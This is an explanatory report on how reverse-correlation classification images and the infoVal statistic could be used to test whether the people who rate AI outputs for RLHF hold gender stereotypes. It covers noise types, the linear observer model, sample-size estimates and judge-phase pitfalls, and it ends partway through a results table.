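# Reverse-correlation classification images as a test for gender stereotypes in the people who rate AI outputs

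## What raters of AI outputs do, and why their mental images might matter

Reverse correlation is a technique from perception psychology for estimating what drives a person's judgements. A researcher shows someone hundreds of pictures that differ only in random variation, asks each time which one looks more like, say, a leader, and averages the random patterns in the pictures the person chose. Psychologists call that average a classification image. They usually lay it over a photograph of a face to get a rough picture of what the person seems to have had in mind.

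Researchers could also try reverse correlation on raters, the people who label, rank or score the outputs of AI systems. Developers use raters' judgements to train chatbots and image generators, and to compare models. If many raters share a mental image of what an engineer or a nurse looks like, and that image affects their ratings, systems trained on those ratings may reproduce it. A questionnaire could easily miss the shared image, and it is less clear whether a classification image would detect it.

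### How a rating reaches a model

In one common version of the job, a rater reads a request sent to a chatbot and two or more candidate replies, then marks which reply is best. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, based on leaked internal documents. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they believe the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of generated replies. According to one of their instruction guides, an excellent reply has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The rater has to decide how much warmth is appropriate, and a stereotype could influence that judgement. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

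Other raters give a yes/no verdict or write free comments (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some label harmful content in outputs. Ordinary users also do a little rating when ChatGPT shows them two replies and asks which they prefer.

Raters often score AI-generated images, and listeners score synthetic voice clips for how natural or pleasant they sound. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in image generators, twelve unpaid students each scored the images in 100 sets of three from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical), without knowing which image came from a stereotyped prompt. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three annotators per video recorded the gender and race they perceived in the person shown, and the researchers used the majority label. They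 acknowledged that such labels rest on the annotators' own "perceptual biases and assumptions". A study that looks for bias in a model can therefore depend on what its raters think a woman looks like.

Some of these judgements are used only for evaluation, where someone averages them and reports a score. Others become training data, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of this procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect raters' comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number for how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

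The second stage is the one that matters most for stereotypes. The standard formula ties the reward model's numbers, r, to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, raters are expected to pick each one half the time. Suppose two replies are equally useful, but one has a manner that people associate with women, and raters pick the other one 55% of the time. The score gap that fits those choices is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of the reply picked more often. In the comparisons alone, this gap looks the same as one caused by a real difference in quality.

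Collecting more labels would do little to reduce the effect of a stereotype that most raters share. Biases that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias stays in the average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about stress and fatigue among raters, as a hypothesis they have yet to test, and the same reasoning applies to stereotypes. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't remove the bias because it is already in the data.

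### Who the raters are

Little is public about who rates AI outputs. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, notes the "limited visibility" into who annotates most of the datasets behind such models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. One item covers the pay, location and legal protections of the people who produce training data, but not their gender, age or background, so a company could satisfy it in full without revealing whether its raters were mostly men. Even on the items the index did include, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had listed data labour among the areas where most or all developers stayed opaque from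 one edition to the next.

Figures on who rates AI outputs are mostly old or partial. Lodoen and Orchard repeat earlier findings that about half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that many were aged 25 to 34, and that Anthropic's were largely white. These findings date from early chat models and are a poor guide to the workforce in 2026. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. About 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had inadequate training, and more than half of those working against a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A sample of 160 can't represent the whole industry, but people who judge quickly and with little guidance probably have more room to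 fall back on first impressions.

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), better-paid raters include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's trainers had "cheated with AI". If a rater pastes the task into a chatbot, the rater's own mental images have little influence on the label.

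An outside auditor cannot draw a representative sample of raters, because nobody outside the companies knows the makeup of the rater population. The developer or its contractor would have to cooperate.

### What counts as a gender-coded preference

A gender-coded preference is a tendency to rate an output higher or lower because of features that people associate with men or women. For example, a rater might read two chatbot-written performance reviews that contain the word "forceful" and differ only in the employee's name, and mark the one about Maria as harsher in tone than the one about Daniel. A rater scoring how accurately images match the prompt "a surgeon after an operation" might give a man in scrubs a 5 and a woman in the same scrubs a 4. A rater who hears the same script in two synthetic voices might score the lower-pitched one as more authoritative.

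A woman can mark down the review about Maria as readily as a man can, so hiring equal numbers of women and men would not by itself remove the preference. In a study of perceived earnings, participants' ethnicity would likewise have been a poor guide to the direction of their bias. Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Picturing Perceptions*, showed 283 American adults pairs of face photographs, asked which person was likely to earn more, and compared the choices with official earnings statistics. White men overestimated their own group's earnings, but Asian participants underestimated the earnings of Asian Americans.

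Openly held views are separate too, since someone may sincerely say in a survey that women make equally good surgeons and still hesitate over the picture. Others give the answer they know is respectable, and Khanna and colleagues cite this weakness of self-report as a reason for using pictures. Psychologists call an association between a group and a trait an implicit stereotype when it affects someone's judgement without the person stating it, and perhaps without their noticing it.

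### What false alarms reveal

Reverse correlation came out of signal detection, the study of how people pick out something faint against a noisy background. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a burst of static or sees a grainy image and reports whether it contained a tone or a shape. If the participant says yes when nothing was there, experimenters ordinarily count the false alarm as an error. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017) explain in *Visualising mental representations*, a primer on the method, that false alarms are worth keeping because the noise on those trials happened to resemble what the participant was expecting. With enough of them, a researcher can work out what the expectation was. The method is called "reverse" because the experimenter supplies only noise and the participant's answers define the signal, which the experimenter would normally choose.

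Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people squares of visual static, 50 pixels by 50, and asked whether they saw an "S". None of the squares contained one, but the observers "firmly believed" that they had seen the letter. After 20,000 trials, the researchers averaged the squares in which people had reported an S, and the average showed an S.

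Suppose an observer expects a dark S, and consider one pixel on its upper curve. Across all trials, that pixel is dark about as often as it is light. When it is dark, the square looks slightly more like an S, so the observer is slightly more likely to say yes. The pixel is therefore dark slightly more often in the yes trials than in the trials overall. A pixel in the corner doesn't affect the answer, so it averages to plain grey. Across all 2,500 pixels, these small excesses trace the letter.

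The observers knew they were looking for an S, so nobody learned anything new about them from the picture. The technique is more interesting for studying stereotypes when the average image contains something the question didn't mention. Brinkman and colleagues give the example of Dutch participants who repeatedly choose the more Moroccan-looking of two faces. If some participants also tend to choose the faces that look more criminal to them, their average will look more criminal too, even though nobody mentioned crime. An auditor could ask AI raters which of two faces looks more like a competent engineer, without mentioning gender, and check whether the average face looks like a man.

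### From a picture to a trained model

An average that looks like a man would still be a long way from evidence about a chatbot. The argument has to pass through these steps in order, and a failure at any one of them stops it:

1. Choices to image. The rater's choices produce an average that differs from what random clicking would have produced.
2. Image to mental template. The picture reflects the weights that the rater gives to different features when judging, and is not a by-product of the starting photograph or of the averaging.
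3. Template to ratings. The same association shifts the rater's scores on real work, where the material may be a paragraph about tax law with no face in it.
4. Ratings to trained model. Enough raters lean the same way for the reward model, and then the model trained on it, to pick up the lean.

Psychologists have worked mainly on the first two steps. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run reverse correlation on people who rate AI outputs as their job, so nobody has followed a stereotype through the whole sequence. The closest recent work is *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), in which participants solved problems under an AI manager whose face came from reverse correlation. The study used these faces to test how the manager's apparent gender changed people's opinion of it, and did not examine AI raters.

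An older study comes closer in one respect, because the participants were paid crowd workers and the result did go into a machine. For *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues generated 150,000 samples of random noise in the numerical code that a vision system uses to describe images. They turned each sample into a picture and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten cents per hundred pictures to say whether they saw a car. The average of the samples in which workers saw one looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. When the researchers asked about sports balls instead, the average from workers in India was reddish and the one from American workers was brown or orange. The researchers guessed that the Indian workers had cricket in mind and the Americans basketball or American football.

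They then used the averages, with no further training, to find objects in real photographs. For televisions, average precision, a standard measure of retrieval accuracy, was 23.8, compared with 2.6 for chance. So crowd workers' expectations can differ by group, show up in an average of noise, and give a classifier usable information. But Vondrick and colleagues put the averages into the classifier deliberately, whereas a stereotype among AI raters would have to reach a model through thousands of ordinary ratings, diluted by everything else that makes one answer better than another.

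## How choices among noisy pictures become a classification image

Suppose an auditor wants to know what people who rate AI outputs picture when they think of a competent engineer. The auditor takes one face, which psychologists call the base image, generates several hundred patterns of random noise, and lays each pattern over the face to make a separate picture. The person who chooses among these pictures is the producer of the classification image, and anyone who later describes or scores the finished image is a judge.

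### The base image

Most researchers use an average of many photographs from a face database. Averaging blurs the outline of the head but leaves the eyes, nose and mouth fairly sharp, which helps the face blend with the noise. For a question about gender, an average of male and female faces is a sensible starting point. *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with such an average.

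The base face limits what the task can recover. If the base has a closed mouth, the noise will rarely produce a convincing open-mouthed grin, even if the producer has one in mind. *Visualising mental representations* reports that the method has done badly at recovering the faces of particular people, except when the base already resembled the person.

### Three kinds of noise

In white noise, the simplest kind, the computer gives every pixel its own random change in brightness, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs 262,144 random numbers. Most of this variation looks like television static and has nothing to do with faces. Even with a face underneath the noise, a 2012 study of emotional expressions by Jack, Caldara and Schyns used 12,000 trials per participant.

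Mangini and Biederman (2004), in *Making the ineffable explicit*, made the task much shorter. Their observers sorted faces in heavy noise as male or female, happy or unhappy, and Tom Cruise or John Travolta. The noise consisted of soft stripes whose brightness rises and falls in a sine wave. In the standard version, the computer builds each pattern from five layers. The coarsest layer is a single patch of stripes covering the whole picture, and the other four are grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 patches, which makes 341 patches in total. Each patch blends 12 sets of stripes, one for each combination of six orientations and two starting positions, and a random number sets the contrast of each set. A whole pattern therefore needs 341 × 12 = 4,092 random numbers.

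The coarse layers can widen a jaw or darken one side of a face, while the fine ones can alter an eyelid. Most social psychologists now use this sine-wave noise. But a detail that the stripes can't form will never appear in the result, however much it matters to the producer.

A newer variant uses Gabor patches, stripes that fade out towards the edges and so leave no visible square borders. In 2014, Van Rijsbergen and colleagues used it to obtain vivid images from 3,240 trials per participant. Their patterns needed 16,380 random numbers only because they added a sixth, finer layer. When *Visualising mental representations* came out in 2017, nobody had tested whether Gabor noise works better than sine-wave noise.

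### Two pictures or four answers

The usual task today is a two-image forced choice. In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception* (2012), Dotsch and Todorov repeatedly showed participants two noisy versions of the same face. Some participants picked the face that looked more trustworthy each time, and others picked the one that looked more untrustworthy, dominant or submissive. The two pictures in a pair had opposite noise, so wherever the pattern lightened one face, it darkened the other by the same amount. This makes the two faces as different as that pattern allows.

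Because no one had told the computer which features to vary, the results could include features few researchers would have thought to test. For example, the dominant face stood out sharply from its background, while the submissive one almost blended into it.

Mangini and Biederman instead showed one picture at a time and offered four answers, such as "probably male", "possibly male", "possibly female" and "probably female". They then averaged only the noise from the "probably" answers. This version records how sure the producer is, but it can fail when the base is far from what the producer has in mind. In 2008 Dotsch and colleagues used a Scandinavian base face to study how Dutch participants pictured Moroccan and Chinese faces. Participants would have answered "probably" to very few noisy versions, so the researchers switched to pairs, where the producer has to pick one picture even if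 neither looks right.

A producer typically completes 300 to 1,000 trials. Millisecond offers a ready-made two-image version for its experiment software, the *Reverse Correlation Task*, which it lists as taking eight minutes. Researchers can also generate the pictures and compute the averages with rcicr, a free package for the statistics language R.

*Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* (Lick, Carpinella and colleagues, 2013) tested how much the number of trials matters. The researchers showed 36 students up to 700 pairs of noisy bodies, all made from one gender-neutral figure seen from behind, and asked which body in each pair looked more like a woman's. They computed separate images from each student's first 100, 300, 500 and 700 choices, and 369 people online judged the images. The judges labelled the "female" images as women 55% of the time after 100 trials,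 63% after 300 and 65% after 700. Lick and colleagues concluded that about 300 trials may be enough for bodies, but warned that faces vary in more ways and might need more trials.

### Averaging and scaling

Once the producer has finished, the computer averages the noise patterns from the chosen pictures, feature by feature, much as Gosselin and Schyns averaged their squares of static. With opposite-noise pairs, the average of the rejected patterns is the exact negative of the average of the chosen ones. Lick and colleagues also turned the rejected patterns into "not-female" images, and judges took these for men 79% of the time. The "not-female" noise is the "female" noise with light and dark swapped, and the students never said what a man looks like, so this result isn't a second measurement. An auditor who asked only about engineers could likewise produce a "non-engineer" face but would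 learn nothing new.

The average is too faint to see at first because random variation that differs from trial to trial mostly cancels. After 300 trials, what remains in each feature is about 6% as strong as in a single pattern. The researcher therefore increases the contrast of the average until its darkest and lightest points match those of the base image, then lays it over the base.

When there are several producers, the researcher has to decide how much to magnify each one's average. Independent scaling stretches every average to the full range, whether it contains signal or only noise, so someone who clicked without looking gets an image with shadows and highlights as bold as anyone else's. Dependent scaling magnifies every average by the same factor, set by how much magnification the average with the widest range can take. *Visualising mental representations* recommends dependent scaling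 to researchers who care how strong each person's signal is, because weak images then stay close to the base. For a group image, the computer averages the producers' unscaled patterns and magnifies the result once.

### Why the average resembles the template

The standard explanation is the linear observer model. It assumes that a producer has a template, which is a list of weights, one for each feature of the picture. The producer scores a picture by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If w is the template and x is the picture, the score is w·x.

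Let b be the base image and n the noise. The producer compares b + n with b − n, and the difference between their scores is

w·(b + n) − w·(b − n) = 2 w·n

The base cancels out, so under this model it doesn't affect the choice, although it strongly affects how the finished image looks. People might choose differently if they saw the same pair again, and the model represents this inconsistency with a random term e, called internal noise. The producer picks b + n whenever w·n + e is above zero, and b − n otherwise.

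Now suppose that the features of the noise are independent of one another, each following a bell curve with mean zero and variance s², and that e has variance t². Call w·n + e the evidence, u. The variance of u is s²|w|² + t², where |w| is the length of the template, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A feature with weight wᵢ has covariance s²wᵢ with the evidence. On trials where the evidence equals u, the average value of that feature is therefore

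s²wᵢu / (s²|w|² + t²)

When u is negative, the producer picks the picture with the opposite noise, which reverses the sign of every feature. In the chosen patterns, u therefore becomes |u|. For a bell curve with mean zero, the average of |u| is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Substituting that in, the average chosen noise tends to

√(2/π) · s²w / √(s²|w|² + t²)

Everything in this expression except w is a positive number that is the same for every feature. So if the producer gives the jaw twice as much weight as the brow and ignores the background, the jaw will stand out twice as much as the brow in the average, and the background will disappear. More internal noise makes the average fainter but doesn't change the pattern. The bell curve isn't essential, because the weighted sum of thousands of small contributions is close to a bell curve anyway.

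Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, proved a more general result for observers with a single template. Each noise pattern can be split into a part that lies along the template and a remainder. The remainder doesn't affect the response, so it averages to zero and leaves only the part along the template. This holds whether the observer compares both pictures, ignores one of them or guesses when the two are close. In some cases that part also averages to zero, but the average doesn't drift towards a wrong pattern.

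A habit of pressing the left key weakens the image without changing its shape. If the habit leads a producer to choose the left picture on 84% of trials, the image loses about 39% of its strength. A producer who always presses left gets only leftover noise.

### How close a few hundred choices come

The formula describes the result of infinitely many trials. To see what 300 choices give, we can set |w|, s and t to 1. A producer with these values picks the picture that better fits their template 75% of the time. The cosine between the average and the template measures how well they match, with 1 for an identical pattern and 0 for an unrelated one.

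The part of the average that reflects the template has length 1/√π, or about 0.56. With d random numbers per pattern and N choices, the leftover noise has length of about √(d/N). The expected cosine is then roughly

0.56 / √(0.32 + d/N)

For sine-wave noise, this gives 0.15 after 300 choices and 0.27 after 1,000. Pooling 50 producers with 300 choices each raises it to 0.73 if they all share the same template, which is a big assumption. The table applies the same calculation to the other kinds of noise, for equally consistent producers.

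| Noise | Random numbers per pattern | Match after 300 choices | After 1,000 | After 15,000 (50 producers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave | 4,092 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Gabor, six layers | 16,380 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| White | 262,144 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Although a match of 0.15 is low, judges could often tell the sex of bodies from individual images based on 300 trials. This is probably partly because people's templates depend mostly on broad shapes. The three coarsest layers of sine-wave noise use only 252 of the 4,092 numbers. If the whole template lies in those layers, and a judge ignores the finer speckle, the expected match is 0.52 after 300 choices and 0.75 after 1,000. Telling a woman's body from a man's is also much easier than recovering every weight in a template. An auditor can reasonably hope that one rater's image will show something as broad as a masculine face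 shape, but shouldn't read much into fine details such as the eyelids.

These numbers also suggest that dependent scaling may not help much. With sine-wave noise and 300 choices, so much noise remains in the average that a person clicking at random would produce a pattern about 99% as long as the real producer's. Magnifying both by the same amount would hardly make the random one look fainter. Because the task yields a picture whatever the producer does, researchers need a statistic such as infoVal, a z-like score for how far an image departs from what random choices would give.

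The same model allows a rough comparison of the two tasks. *Visualising mental representations* noted in 2017 that nobody had compared them formally. The tasks give almost the same amount of information per trial if each look at a picture adds as much internal noise as there is signal, a producer in the four-answer task uses all four answers equally often, and the researcher weights those answers optimally. Four answers would work better if producers were more consistent than this, but pairs are probably the safer choice for raters who work fast under time pressure, since they would work better when producers are less consistent.

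### When one person has more than one template

The derivation assumed that the producer has one template, adds up weighted features, and applies the same standard throughout. It also assumed that the noise features are independent. If they are correlated, the average spreads weight from one feature to its neighbours unless the researcher corrects for the correlation. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls the linear template a "strong" assumption and warns that the classification image may be distorted when that assumption fails.

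The one-template assumption seems to fail even in very simple tasks. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, showed four observers a faint white square in one of four positions, hidden in noise, and asked whether it was above or below the centre. An observer with a single template for "above" would give the upper left and upper right positions equal weight on every trial. The four observers instead gave about 2.5 times as much weight to whichever of the two held the square, as if they had a separate template for each. On 135 trials the one-template and several-template models strongly predicted opposite answers, and the observers' answers matched the several-template model on 113 of them. In a second task, with striped patterns, the classification images again suggested several templates, but the several-template model predicted individual answers only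 slightly better.

In the two-image task, an either-or rule leaves no trace of itself. Suppose a producer thinks a competent engineer looks like either a certain kind of man or a certain kind of woman, and picks whichever picture comes closer to one of the two. Let a be how well the noise on the left fits the man and b how well it fits the woman. If the base fits both equally well, the left picture's best fit is the larger of a and b. The right picture has the opposite noise, so its fits are −a and −b, and its best fit is minus the smaller of a and b. The difference between the two pictures is

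max(a, b) + min(a, b) = a + b

The average shows a face between the man and the woman, which may not resemble anyone the producer had in mind. A producer with one blended template would give the same average, as would a producer who required a face to fit both templates at once.

If the two templates are opposites, they cancel out and the blend is blank. A producer who looked for either a very masculine or a very feminine face would find the two pictures equally good on every trial and would choose at random. Real templates for men and women are unlikely to be perfect opposites, but judges mostly took Lick and colleagues' reversed female bodies for men, so much of the two templates could still cancel out. An auditor who gets a blank image therefore can't conclude that gender played no part in the choices.

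If the base image looks much more like the man than the woman, most choices will depend on the man's template, and the average will make it seem that the producer pictures only men. This is a good reason to use a base midway between the two.

Gold and colleagues detected the separate templates by sorting trials according to where the square really was, but a face task has no hidden signal to sort by. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews techniques for another option, finding pairs of features that matter jointly. These techniques won't work on the choices in an opposite-noise task. The product of two features is the same in both pictures of a pair, because both signs flip, so the choice provides no information about the product. An auditor who suspects an either-or rule would do better to use single pictures, or pairs with unrelated noise.

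Small changes in a task can also alter how people decide. When three of Pritchett and Murray's observers judged whether a black disk came before or after a white one, their choices fitted a simple comparison of two scores. Nine others judged which of two side-by-side disks was brighter, and their choices fitted no standard model. These nine may also have been monitoring irrelevant parts of the display, which amounts to using several templates and blurs the classification image. Face tasks usually show the two pictures side by side as well.

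A rater's way of judging may also change during the task. Becoming stricter about what counts as "probably male" does little harm, because each half of the session still reflects the same template. Changing the template does more harm. If a rater judges the first 150 pairs by how masculine the face looks and the next 150 by how friendly it looks, the average tends towards a mixture of the two templates. If those templates are unrelated and equally strong, the mixture would match each at only 0.71, even with unlimited trials. If the rater instead gives up halfway and clicks at random, the expected match after 300 choices falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. Pritchett and Murray discarded the data of a fourth observer whose performance worsened sharply during the experiment, probably from loss of motivation.

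Comparing an image from the first half of the trials with one from the second half is a nearly useless check for a single producer with 300 trials of sine-wave noise. In the worked example, the two images would have an expected correlation of only about 0.01 even if the template never changed, and chance alone moves the correlation by about 0.016 in either direction. Vondrick and colleagues used a simpler safeguard with their crowd workers. They mixed in occasional easy pictures with known answers, kept only the work of people who scored well above chance on them, and left those pictures out of the final average. This detects workers who have stopped looking, but not those who have switched from judging masculinity to judging friendliness.

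## Telling a real image from averaged noise

Even random clicking produces a classification image, so an auditor who expects to find a masculine engineer may well see a heavy jaw in leftover noise. Brinkman and colleagues warn that outside judges who rate the images can also find meaning in pure noise, and that their scores depend on which other images they see. For example, a male-looking face gets a different score among female-looking faces than among other male-looking ones.

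### Comparing the image with random clicking

Brinkman and colleagues devised infoVal, short for "informational value", so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on such opinions. The calculation starts with the length of the averaged noise pattern before any magnification. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If a producer keeps choosing pictures with a dark brow, the brow remains after averaging and makes the pattern longer. Random choices have less in common, so more of their noise cancels out and the pattern is shorter.

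The computer then simulates 10,000 people who see the same pictures and choose at random, and finds the length of each one's average. The score is

infoVal = (real length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a simulated length and the median. For a bell curve, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An infoVal of 3 therefore means the image is three standard deviations longer than a typical random one, and researchers usually take anything above 1.96 as evidence of a signal. Older tests can show where in the image the signal lies, but unlike infoVal, they require the researcher to first decide how much to smooth the image.

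When the signal is weak, the score grows in proportion to the number of trials, N. Let A be the length of the part of the average that reflects the template, and L the length of the leftover noise. The two parts are nearly at right angles, so the total length is about √(A² + L²). For a weak signal, that is roughly L + A²/(2L), so the signal adds about A²/(2L). L and the spread of the simulated lengths are both proportional to 1/√N, so dividing the added length by the spread gives a score proportional to A²N.

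With a weak signal, doubling the number of trials should roughly double the infoVal. A producer who answers at random half the time has half the signal but only a quarter of the infoVal.

Dotsch's *rcicr* package (2026) runs the 10,000 simulations by default. It can also repeat them with new random numbers, which is worth doing when a score falls close to 1.96. In *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019) reported two mistakes in the original infoVal code and warned that the more serious one inflated the scores. The *Erratum to* that comment, which Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues wrote with Brinkman and Dotsch the following year, withdrew the claim about the more serious one. The remaining mistake, a different way of measuring length, had little effect. In one typical case, correcting it changed the detection rate from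 55.3% to 55.5%.

### How much random clicking the score can tolerate

Brinkman and colleagues tested infoVal on simulated producers that picked the brighter of two opposite noise patterns. On a fixed share of trials, they picked at random. The table gives the percentage of these producers that scored above 1.96 when they judged brightness across the whole picture.

| Trials | Half the choices random | Three quarters random | All random |
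|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 78.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| 500 | 97.8% | 30.3% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 56.4% | 4.0% |

The last column shows the false alarm rate, which stays close to the intended 5%. With 300 trials, infoVal usually detects producers who pay attention on half the trials, but it misses more than 80% of those who pay attention on a quarter of them.

Detection also depends on how much of the picture the producer uses. When the simulated producers judged only the central quarter, infoVal detected 99.8% of the half-random producers and 40.2% of the three-quarters-random ones after 300 trials. Even when they judged only a spot of 32 by 32 pixels, the rates were 99.4% and 32.6%. A face template probably covers an area between that spot and the whole picture, so the table probably understates detection slightly for an audit.

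Longer sessions can lower the expected score if raters get bored. Suppose a rater concentrates for 150 trials and then clicks at random. In a 300-trial session, half the choices carry signal, and A²N is proportional to 0.5² × 300 = 75. In a 500-trial session, it is proportional to 0.3² × 500 = 45, so the extra 200 trials lower the expected score by 40%. Brinkman and colleagues make the same point with their simulations of the central quarter, where the chance of detection falls from nearly 100% to around 74%.

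### Real producers picturing men and women

Brinkman and colleagues then ran the task with 62 students in a laboratory in Utrecht and 89 people online. Each participant saw 1,000 pairs of noisy faces, made from an average of male and female faces. About half of each group chose the face that looked more like a typical man, and the others chose the one that looked more like a typical woman. The task took 34 minutes on average.

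The laboratory producers had a mean infoVal of 3.9, and 68% scored above 1.96. The online producers had a mean of 2.9, and 54% scored above 1.96. Both groups included people with scores above 10 and people with scores below zero, whose images had a smaller norm than a typical random image. In the simulations, similar average scores occurred when between half and three quarters of the answers were random.

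Gender is close to a best case for an auditor, because almost everyone has a clear idea of how men's and women's faces differ. Yet after 1,000 trials, nearly half the online producers had images that the test couldn't distinguish from random clicking. Far fewer people probably have as clear an idea of a competent engineer's face. Brinkman and colleagues recommend at least 500 trials for judgements of gender and expect subtler judgements to need more. But they found that going well beyond 500 helped online producers little, and they suggest recruiting more people instead.

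The group images did much better than the individual ones. The laboratory and internet group images correlated at 0.84 for men's faces and 0.87 for women's, even though many of the individual internet images had failed the test.

Three to five days later, 67 of the online producers repeated the whole task. Their infoVal in the first session accounted for 63% of the variation between people in how closely their two images matched. The same producers also scored each other's images for masculinity or femininity, and infoVal accounted for 36% of the variation in those scores. The researchers had invited back only people who took longer than 300 milliseconds on at least two thirds of their trials, so the retest left out the most careless producers.

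### What a high or low score means

InfoVal measures how consistently a producer chooses, so researchers still have to find out what the choices were based on. The simulated producers had no representation of a face or a stereotype and picked the brighter pattern. When none of their answers were random, all of them scored above 1.96 after just 100 trials. A rater given the word "engineer" could score just as high by always choosing the brighter face, or the one that seems to be looking at the camera.

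The score is also the same for an image and its negative, because swapping light and dark doesn't change the length. If the experiment software recorded some raters' choices the wrong way round, their images would flip from masculine to feminine, but their infoVals would stay the same. The free R package rcicrdiagnostics checks such data for reversed answers, duplicated trials, a bias towards one answer and suspicious response times.

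Response times are a useful clue to carelessness. In Brinkman and colleagues' data, people whose median response took under 750 milliseconds tended to have low infoVals, and scores levelled off once the median reached around 1,500 milliseconds. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* (Kevane and Koopmann-Holm, 2021) uses data from 12 studies to develop further checks for people who seem not to be following the instructions, for trial-order effects, and for pairs of pictures too similar to allow a real choice.

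Excluding every rater with an infoVal below 1.96 could seriously distort an audit, although Brinkman and colleagues offer this as an option for studies of individual images. A conscientious rater with no particular picture of an engineer would choose almost at random and get a low score. Excluding such people would leave mainly those with a strong mental image, so the workforce would look more uniform in its stereotypes than it is. Response times and occasional easy trials with a known answer are safer grounds for exclusion, because a rater can pass both without having a stereotype.

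According to its changelog, rcicrdiagnostics used to fail a study if too few producers had an infoVal above 1.96. It now passes a study if the median infoVal is positive and issues a warning otherwise, because the size of the scores depends on the task and on what people are asked to picture.

### Why judges can agree about an accident

Most social psychologists use a two-phase design to find out what an image shows. Producers make the images in the first phase, and in the second, new judges score them on a trait such as masculinity. Researchers have usually given the judges only the group images, one for each condition, because individual images are so noisy.

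Suppose an auditor compares how raters at two contractors picture engineers, using 25 raters from each. The two workforces don't actually differ, but their group images will differ slightly because each contains leftover noise and the quirks of 25 particular people. By chance, one image has a slightly heavier jaw. The auditor shows both images to 90 judges, and most of them notice the jaw. An ordinary statistical test treats this as 90 independent pieces of evidence about the contractors, even though all the judges saw the same two images.

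Suppose the accidental difference between the two images has a standard deviation one fifth as large as the spread in the judges' individual opinions of that difference. By a rough calculation, a test meant to give 5% false positives would then give about 19% with 30 judges and about 36% with 90. Adding judges raises the false-positive rate because they measure the accidental difference more precisely.

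Cone and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, report their estimate that about 66% of past research might have inflated false positive rates. That doesn't mean two thirds of the findings are false. Schmitz and colleagues expect replication problems but knew of no reports of any. Before relying on a published difference between group images, an auditor should still check whether judges also scored the individual images.

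### Individual images and larger sets of faces

The standard remedy is to have judges score each producer's image separately, then analyse the scores with a mixed model. The model accounts for differences between producers as well as between judges, so the result can apply to other raters like those in the sample. In the two-contractor example, the auditor would have 25 images from each contractor, and an image with a heavy jaw would count as only one of those 25.

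Individual images take more work to make and to judge. If 50 raters each spent 34 minutes on 1,000 trials, they would do about 28 hours of paid work. In their second experiment, Schmitz and colleagues had 1,100 individual images and 252 judges, each of whom scored 88. That gave about 20 scores per image, and judges took a median of half a second per score. The researchers had planned to exclude judges who took less than a second per image, but dropped the rule because it would have removed 94% of the judges. As a compromise between individual and group images, they mention making one image for each of several subgroups.

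Schmitz and colleagues tried to get better individual images in less time by showing more faces at once. In their "brief" task, producers choose from 12 or 20 noisy faces per trial, half of which use the opposite noise of the other half. A larger set makes it more likely that at least one face resembles what the producer has in mind.

They tested this by having Americans choose the most Chinese-looking face. In the first experiment, 66 producers each saw 720 faces, arranged as 360 pairs, 60 sets of 12 or 36 sets of 20. Producers took 10.8 minutes on average with the pairs and 5.7 with the larger sets. Judges saw no clear difference in quality between the resulting images, and the mean infoVals of 1.54, 1.93 and 1.74 didn't differ significantly either.

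The second experiment had 300 producers and compared the tasks in three ways. Judges scored the individual images from 0 to 6 for how Chinese they looked.

| What the tasks had in common | Judges' score: pairs | Judges' score: 12 or 20 faces | infoVal: pairs | infoVal: 12 or 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.28 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Number of trials | 2.15 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
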